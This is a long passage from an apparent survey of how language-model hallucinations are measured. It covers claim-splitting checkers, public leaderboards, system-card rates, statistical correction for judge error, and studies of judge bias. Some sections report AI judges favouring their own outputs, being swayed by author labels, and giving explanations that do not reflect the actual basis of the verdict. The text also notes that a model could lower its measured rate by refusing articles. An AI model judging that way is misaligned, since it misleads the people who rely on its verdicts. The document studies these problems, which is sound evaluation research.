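In Tran, Mai and Le's *CREDENCE* (2026), a language model splits a statement into claims, and the system then checks them against a set of rules. Each claim should make one assertion, the claims together should keep every name and number in the statement, and no two should have nearly the same meaning. If the list breaks a rule, the system repairs it with at most one further call to the language model. To test the effect on fact-checking, Tran and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to split statements and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on entailment to check the claims.

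| Dataset | Unsplit | CREDENCE | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

CREDENCE beat unsplit checking on all five datasets, while FActScore-style splitting did worse than unsplit checking on three. The largest gain, 26 points on the scientific claims in SciFact, is hard to attribute to splitting. Only 12% of those claims join two or more separate assertions with a conjunction, so correcting all of them would have raised accuracy by at most 12 points.

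The scoring rule may account for some of the rest. The paper describes two rules, one that takes the majority verdict across the claims and one that counts the whole statement as refuted if any claim is refuted. The second rule makes "refuted" verdicts more likely, and "refuted" was the right answer for 124 of the 188 SciFact claims. A checker that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%, well above the unsplit result.

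The paper's own example also works only with the second rule. In it, a claim says that a gene variant increases two substances in neurons and causes the neurons to degenerate. The checker accepted the claim as a whole. After splitting, it accepted the two correct parts and rejected the one about degeneration. The claim would still have passed under majority voting, by two to one.

In HallDetect, the system from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, a small language model extracts the claims and an entailment classifier compares each one with the source, both whole and cut into 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. A claim's score is the highest probability of entailment from any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. For "nine weeks" in the bridge summary, the entailment probability should be near 0 and the contradiction probability near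 1, so the claim would score about −1. FENICE would probably have given it about 0. HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, and the whole text fails if any claim scores zero or below.

The table shows results on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries from QAGS. The ranges cover three different language models as extractor.

| Method | Share of flags that were right | Hallucinated summaries caught | F1 |
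|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, unsplit | 83% | 52% | 0.64 |
| HallDetect | 58–64% | 96–100% | 0.73–0.77 |

HallDetect caught nearly every hallucinated summary but raised many more false alarms. The unsplit classifier also had to process the whole article at once, which Laban and colleagues had already shown such classifiers do poorly. Much of the gain could therefore come from splitting the source rather than the summary, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. It calls a comparison with MiniCheck the most important next experiment.

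### Order, cause and contrast

A list of claims can also lose information about how the claims relate. Suppose a source says that the Marlow bridge closed for nine days while engineers replaced cables, and that a ship struck it a month later. A summary could put the collision first, then the closure, then the repair. A reader would conclude that the ship damaged the bridge and forced it to close. But the source supports each separate claim, so the summary would get a perfect score under the support rule, the contradiction rule and the strict rule.

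*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) creates the false texts in its benchmark, MontageLie, by changing the order of events in accurate ones. A language model breaks an accurate text into a sequence of events, and a program shuffles them. The model then writes a new text one event at a time, with an instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. It gets the events one at a time because a model given the whole shuffled list often fails to keep the shuffled order. Each accurate text yields four false ones, at four levels of difficulty that depend on how much the order has changed.

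A claim-based metric can catch these lies only if the extractor states the order of events as a claim, such as "the closure came after the collision". A judge that reads the whole text sees the order, but it still has to notice that it differs from the order in the source.

Magomere and colleagues try to prevent such losses during extraction. Their splitter first identifies relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation, then lists claims that must preserve them.

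Splitting can also remove or weaken attribution. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore-style splitting turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. In another case, it weakened the link between a claim about some photographs and the Facebook post that made it. A checker would then test a stronger claim than the original text made.

### Human labels that follow the average

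All of these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but annotators who give a single label to a whole summary may not apply the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often accept a summary when most of it is right. The bridge summary fails the strict rule, but only the last of its three sentences contains errors, so an annotator who went by the overall impression might accept it.

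To test this, Zhang and colleagues had five open models judge every sentence of each summary. They combined the verdicts by taking either the lowest (the strict rule) or the average, and calculated how well each result correlated with the human label for the whole summary. If the average correlates at least as well as the lowest, that suggests the human labelers were averaging.

Another possible explanation is the judge's false alarms, which distort the lowest verdict more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before the test stopped being valid. An annotator labeled 492 sentences, and all five judges had error rates below that limit.

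They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, and an annotator reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge.

| Dataset | Correlation, lowest verdict | Correlation, average | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences with real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
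| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two datasets. Small gaps don't rule out the bias, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

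HaluEval, however, is weak evidence about annotators. It pairs a reference summary with a deliberately hallucinated one, so its "faithful" labels probably depend more on where a summary came from than on anyone checking each sentence. Some of the errors in those references are stray website text. The evidence for averaging bias therefore comes mainly from AggreFact-Other, which has 644 summaries averaging about two sentences each.

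Both AggreFact sets come from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Tang and colleagues used. If the reviewed sentences from AggreFact-Other are typical, roughly 31% of its "faithful" summaries contain a real error (40% × 22/28). A perfect checker that applied the strict rule would mark those summaries as unfaithful, and each would count as a false alarm. The checker's balanced accuracy could not exceed about 84%, and a more lenient checker might score higher. Developers who choose a metric by its agreement with such labels may therefore pick one that misses small errors, and a model trained on the labels could learn to miss them too.

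This could also affect the splitting test. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single sentences, where human labels matched the average of the claims' verdicts better than the lowest verdict. One of the two datasets they used for this, TofuEval, is also part of LLM-AggreFact. If splitting helped GPT-4 find a small error that the annotators had let pass, the benchmark would have counted that as a mistake, so the change of 0.3 points may understate the benefit. Measuring the benefit properly would require human verdicts on the individual claims.

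## Vectara and FACTS Grounding: publishing hallucination rates

Vectara and Google DeepMind each run a public leaderboard that compares many models' hallucination rates on the same set of documents. AI companies also report rates for their own models in system cards, which describe a model at its launch. Automated judges produce all of these rates, so the judges' errors affect them.

### Vectara's leaderboard

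Vectara's leaderboard dates from 2023 and works in three steps:

1. *Summarize.* Each model summarizes a fixed set of articles. The current prompt tells it to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length.
2. *Detect.* The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a detector that Vectara trained for this purpose, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. Any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
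3. *Count.* The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags.

HHEM gives one score for a whole summary and extracts no claims. If it worked perfectly, the bridge summary would add one to a model's count of hallucinated summaries, even if the design award were the only error.

The rate covers only the articles a model summarized, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate. Its chart of the top 25 models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time. A model could still lower its hallucination rate by refusing some articles. If it would hallucinate on 10 of 100, refusing five of those would cut its rate from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95).

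The original set had about 1,000 mostly short articles, and over time the best models came to have similar scores on it. In late 2025 Vectara replaced it with a private set of more than 7,700 articles, up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device.

Rates rose on the new set, and stronger models didn't always have lower rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models trained to reason may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids. Another possible reason is that a model can get a low rate by mostly copying sentences. Vectara didn't test either explanation in its announcement, or give error rates for HHEM on the new articles.

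### FaithBench and FaithJudge

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM on four sets of human-labeled summaries. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% when given whole summaries, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with the better of two prompts.

FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, has 75 articles from the original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. FaithBench selected articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed, so HHEM's 52.6% on this set probably understates its usual accuracy. Annotators labeled unsupported or contradicted material "unwanted", material that was true but missing from the article "benign", and unclear cases "questionable". If the Marlow bridge were real and had won its award, the award would be benign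 and the nine weeks unwanted.

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, which uses these annotations as examples. When the judge checks a summary, its prompt also contains the other nine summaries of the same article, with each hallucination marked and labeled. The table gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench, leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. The middle column shows each judge's best result from three prompts without examples.

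| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With o3-mini as judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. The examples did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's score, but they raised the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 14 points.

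FaithBench may exaggerate the benefit because its articles were chosen to be hard for detectors. The examples also helped on RAGTruth, whose annotated answers come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. o3-mini's balanced accuracy there rose from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

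The examples probably help by showing the judge which parts of an article models tend to get wrong. If an annotator had already marked "nine weeks" in another summary of the bridge source, that example would direct the judge to check the length of the closure. The examples wouldn't help in this way with an error that no earlier model had made. The method also needs human annotations for every article, so nobody can apply it directly to new documents.

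In the same tests, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked a list of claims and about 77% when it read whole summaries. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on claims, averaging 67.8% against about 58% on whole summaries. The two methods also used different prompts, but the results fit the earlier finding that splitting helps weaker judges more.

### FaithJudge's rankings and rates

Tamber and colleagues ranked FaithBench's ten models by how many of their summaries people had marked as containing any kind of hallucination, then compared this ranking with those from FaithJudge and the HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed the human order for six and the HHEM leaderboard for 16. A random ranking would reverse half of the pairs on average. Part of HHEM's disagreement may be because its leaderboard covered many articles that FaithBench left out.

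Vectara now runs a FaithJudge leaderboard alongside the HHEM one. It uses 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 7.6%, and GPT-4o had 15.9%. The RAGTruth part excludes sources on which none of the earlier models hallucinated, so rates on ordinary documents would probably be lower.

When Tamber and colleagues changed the judge, the ranking stayed fairly stable but the rates did not. The rates below, calculated from the published counts, are for three models, with each model judging all three.

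| Responses from | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

o3-mini's rate more than triples between the most lenient judge and the strictest. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last, including Llama 4 Maverick itself. A majority vote of the three was more accurate than o3-mini alone on three of the four parts of the benchmark, but the leaderboard uses only o3-mini, to save money.

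### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's leaderboard uses a panel of language models from different companies as judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents averaging about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The requests include questions, summaries and rewrites, and each comes with an instruction to answer only from the document. Half are private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

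The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the strict rule, a response passes only if every claim that needs support has it. Each judge's score for a model is the share of the model's responses that it passes, and the published score is the average of the three judges' scores. A response that two judges pass therefore counts as two-thirds of a pass, not as a full pass by majority vote.

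Vague answers would do well under this rule. Asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that it "faced challenges", which the report supports but which doesn't help the user. The judges therefore also decide whether a response addresses the request. This check is lenient, because all three judges must reject a response to disqualify it, and each of them seems to have missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate responses in a test set. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

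Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the main check on about 400 human-labeled responses. When asked for a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the hallucinated responses. With another prompt, which had it label each sentence and quote the evidence for it, GPT-4o passed only 32%, but false alarms rose from 1% to 17%. Splitting may not explain all of the improvement, because this prompt also told the judge to be very strict. With a similar prompt that lacked that instruction, GPT-4o passed 53%.

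### Does the panel remove self-preference?

Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favor their own output. On average, they report, each judge rated its own responses 3.23% higher than those of other models. That figure is hard to interpret because a judge's own responses may have been better than those of the weaker models on the list. In the published scores, before the check for inadequate responses, GPT-4o passed 73.8% of its own responses and 74.6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

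The judges differed much more in strictness. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed about 87% of GPT-4o's responses, 13 percentage points more than GPT-4o itself did. Averaging the judges' scores handles this well, since the same three judges score every model.

Averaging the judges' scores handles self-preference less well when some companies have no judge on the panel. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same requests but replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. If each judge scored its own company's models three points too high, Google's and OpenAI's models would each gain 1.5 points in the average, and Anthropic's and xAI's would gain nothing.

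The table shows both panels' errors on human-labeled responses. The figures for the second panel follow from its published precision and recall.

| Judge | Hallucinated responses passed | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *First panel* | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| *Second panel* | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

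The new judges in the second panel scored higher on macro-F1 than all three old ones when tested on the same set. The second panel's scores look no better than the first's, but they come from a different and apparently harder test set. However, about 79% of the responses in that set were faithful, so a judge that marked every response faithful would have been right more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%).

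### FACTS Grounding scores since the update

The updated benchmark is one of four in a larger suite. The others test questions about images, questions answered from memory, and questions that need a web search. Cheng and colleagues average the four into an overall score, and Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8. On Grounding alone it came fourth:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
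| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The image benchmark uses the contradiction rule and tests coverage separately. People list the essential facts for each image, and a response passes if it includes them and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One response about a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's name as white instead of black.

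A model's hallucination rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of the summaries it wrote for Vectara's benchmark and failed 31% of the FACTS Grounding requests, while its average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 61.9%.

### Claim-level graders in system cards

For GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI used a grader with web access to check the claims in each response. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

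OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from that launch, gives these results for prompts typical of ChatGPT users:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

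Publishing all three columns makes it harder for a model to score well by making few claims. But the first two columns use different standards. GPT-5's reasoning model made about 7.5 claims per response. If 4.5% of them were wrong, independently, about 29% of responses would contain an error. Only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

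OpenAI has kept reporting claim-level rates. According to the news site Aigazine, the card for GPT-5.2 gave these figures, again from a grader with web access:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's reasoning model appears in both tables. In the later test, its claim-level rate is about a quarter of the earlier one, but its response-level rate is about 50% higher. The prompts, the grader or the claim-counting method must have changed, so rates from different cards can't be ranked together.

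Most of the 2026 figures are relative, including those in the GPT-5.5 card, which compared the model with its predecessor. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for errors. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to about 1%, and a user deciding whether to trust medical answers would need to know which.

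### What judge error does to a low rate

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries, and the judge flags 80% of those but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge flags 40 of the 50 with hallucinations and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 without. The measured hallucination rate is 87.5 out of 1,000, or 8.75%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

The same judge would measure the correct rate for a model with a true rate of 20%, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. It overstates rates below 20% and understates rates above it. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the rate a leaderboard reports. They also make progress look smaller. If the true rate halved from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 8.75% to about 6.9%.

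The correction reverses the arithmetic, as in the FActScore example:

> true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. If the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, the judge's flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If the two rates are close, small errors in either can change the result a lot, as Fiedler warns.

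Estimating the catch rate requires summaries that people have marked as hallucinated, and estimating the false alarm rate requires summaries they have marked as good. When the true hallucination rate is low, errors in the false alarm rate matter more. In the example, estimating the false alarm rate at 4% instead of 5% would change the corrected rate from 5% to 6.3%, while estimating the catch rate at 70% instead of 80% would change it to 5.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for allocating the labels to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

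### How many labels it takes

Suppose people label 1,000 summaries chosen at random from one model, and the judge alone scores another 7,700. With the rates above, the corrected estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.1 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a narrower interval of ±1.4 points, so in this case the correction is worse than ignoring the judge.

Fiedler also tests an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

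> estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other summaries − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the 7,700 summaries than of the labeled ones, the labeled sample probably had slightly too few hallucinations, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the uncertainty. In the example, the interval narrows to about ±1.1 points.

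The older formula can, in principle, use the same labels for every model on a leaderboard, whereas PPI++ needs labels for each one. Reusing labels saves a lot of work but assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model, and that assumption did not hold in Fiedler's tests.

FACTS Grounding gives reason to doubt the assumption. On its human-labeled set, the two current judges passed an average of 78% of faithful responses and 42% of hallucinated ones. If those rates held for every model, a perfect model would score about 78, so GPT-5.2's 76 would be close to the maximum. A model that hallucinated in every response would score 42, but o3 scored 36, so the formula would give it a negative share of faithful responses. Some of o3's responses may have failed because they didn't address the request. If that doesn't explain the low score, the judges were probably harsher on o3 than on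 the labeled responses, or the set, which had only 68 hallucinated responses, was too small to measure the rates well.

A measured rate of zero can mislead too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that reported no failures in a batch, even though it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Without human labels to show what share of failures a judge catches, a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. If labels showed that a judge catches 20% of failures, and it flagged none of 1,000 responses, the true rate would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

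### Close rankings

If a judge makes the same errors on two models, it shrinks the gap between them but keeps them in the right order. With the rates above, true rates of 5% and 4% become 8.75% and 8%. A small difference in false alarms is enough to reverse them:

| | True rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 80% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Model B | 4% | 80% | 6% | 9.0% |

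Model B hallucinates less but ranks lower. Its false alarm rate could be higher because it writes longer summaries or more often rephrases text that Model A copies.

Scoring more documents doesn't fix this. The usual confidence interval covers only the choice of documents, not the judge's errors. With 7,700 articles, that interval extends only about 0.6 points either side of a measured rate of 8.75%, so a gap of 1.2 points looks reliable. Even with 1,000 human labels for each model and PPI++, the gap between two models with true rates near 5% would be uncertain by about 1.6 points, or somewhat less if people labeled both models' summaries of the same articles. Models closer together than that are best treated as tied.

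## Experiments on judges' bias and consistency

A judge's errors may not change a ranking if they affect every text equally. The experiments in this section test for errors that depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as who wrote a summary, what label it carries or how many claims share a prompt. In many of them, the judge picks the better of two texts instead of checking claims against a source, so the results may only partly apply to claim checking.

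### Changing the label but not the summary

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels alone can change which of two summaries a judge prefers. For each document, one language model wrote two summaries that said the same thing in different words. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then picked the better summary and explained their choice. They did this 1,000 times without labels, then again with summary 1 labeled as a language model's work and summary 2 as a traditional program's. A third condition used placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information.

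The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | Author labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 86% | 68% |
| Mistral | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 46% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr | 51% | 100% | 92% |

The author labels moved every judge toward summary 1 by 29 to 49 percentage points. The judges never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Two people compared 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively.

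It is less clear what the judges were responding to. Tapwal and colleagues report conflicting results from swapping the author labels. In one table, the judges still preferred summary 1 at least 75% of the time, but in another they moved toward summary 2. If the first table is right, the presence of a label may have mattered more than its content.

The explanations also changed, even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues measured whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label or of the other label. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's were closer to the favored label, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges. They also report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by the paper's formula.

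### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

The judges' prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it. Even near-identical summaries always differ in some way that can be cited as a strength, so the label may have determined the verdict even when the explanation is that summary 1 is clearer.

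Asking for the reasoning first doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how the judge reached its verdict either. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues that they left out of their step-by-step reasoning, according to Tapwal and colleagues. Explanations can still be worth asking for, even though they may not be true, because they made ChatGPT's grades more accurate in Chiang and Lee's experiments.

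A more direct test is to change the evidence that the judge cites. If the judge rejects "nine weeks" in the bridge summary because the source has "nine days", an experimenter can change the source to "nine weeks" and run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the words the judge quoted.

### Quoting evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect evidence before it can state a preference:

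1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the text that supports each note.
2. It scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

With Proof-Before-Preference, the author labels raised the share of verdicts for summary 1 by at most one percentage point. When the correct labels replaced swapped ones, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% when they gave a verdict directly. Adding redundant text to one summary moved no more than 2% of verdicts toward it, compared with 4% to 11% of direct verdicts.

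A prompt that only told the judge to evaluate the same four criteria made the bias worse, with the author labels changing 55% to 71% of verdicts. That prompt still asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have reasoned through the criteria before deciding.

These results probably overstate how useful the remedy is. With no labels, Proof-Before-Preference led the judges to call 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. That was usually the right answer here, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have looked even more resistant to labels while missing the real differences it must notice to catch hallucinations.

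For claim checking, the equivalent is to have the judge quote the relevant source sentence before giving its verdict. A program can then check that the quotation is in the source, but it can't check a general remark about accuracy this way. In the FACTS Grounding tests, GPT-4o accepted far fewer hallucinated responses when its prompt required quotations, although that prompt also included an instruction to be very strict.

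### Recognition or familiarity

In 2023, G-Eval gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's summaries, which raised the possibility of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and which one it had written.

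Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The pattern also held when models were trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

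Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a different explanation, that judges prefer familiar text whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Their data were pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared, with no source to check against. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

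Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity responses more than people did. This preference was about as strong whether or not the model had written the response. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but they couldn't get its perplexities, so its self-preference remains unexplained.

A later comparison favors recognition over familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check the predictions. When a judge identified a failing program as its own, it wrongly predicted a pass 1.88 times as often as it did for unrelated models' programs. For its own programs that it failed to identify, the ratio was 0.72. Familiarity explained less, since the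 ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs. However, approval may partly cause recognition, if a judge is more likely to identify a program as its own when the program looks correct to it.

### Errors that look like self-preference

A judge can also pick its own bad answer because the question is hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. They count it as self-preference only if the judge votes for its own bad answer more than for the substitute.

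The self-preference disappeared on Panickssery and colleagues' summarization task. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 47% to 49% of being better, and gave other models' inferior summaries a probability 18 to 23 percentage points higher. These averages come from only 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior.

Across all four studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models still showed a clear bias on other tasks. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B favored its own wrong answers by 19 points on multiple-choice questions.

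Labels can produce a similar bias even when the judge has no writing to recognize. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models picked story elements from a fixed list and graded one another's selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference once the analysis controlled for selection quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same grades. The same selections averaged 4.9 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labeled as another model's. Removing model names from the judge's prompt is therefore a simple precaution.

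*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that language models judging medical answers ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. Because the judges ranked the same answers, differences in quality between models can't explain the gap. But the study had no physicians' ratings, so in some cases the judge that favored its own answer may have been right.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and mixed judges

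The test by Pombal and colleagues resembles claim checking more closely than these pairwise tests do, because its judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. They still saw the whole response, which a claim checker doesn't need to see. Some criteria were instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and others were tests of computer programs.

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge passed criteria that its own output had failed, divided by the same rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also tested majority voting by a panel of five judges from different model families. The table compares each judge's ratio with the panel's ratio for the same model's outputs.

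| Model | Instructions, alone | Instructions, panel | Programs, alone | Programs, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

GPT-5's high ratio of 20 could come from a small number of errors on its own programs, because 97% of its verdicts on programs were correct and it rarely passed other models' failing programs. It may also have misread some problems in the same way when writing a program and when judging it. A judge that misread "nine days" as "nine weeks" while summarizing the bridge source could make the same mistake while checking the summary, even if it had no preference for its own work.

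The panel reduced the bias on programs for four of the five models but didn't remove it. On instructions, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes. Even on criteria that every model had failed, they agreed more than chance would predict, and that extra agreement had to come from shared errors. Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the panel makes, and neither can averaging scores, as the FACTS panel does.

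### ACUEval: judging claims without the summary

Wan, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *ACUEVAL*, argue that claim checking reduces self-preference if the judge is never given the summary and the source together. Their system extracts claims from the summary without the source, then checks each claim against the source without the summary. The score is the average probability of a "yes" verdict. StableBeluga 2, a version of Llama 2 70B, does both steps.

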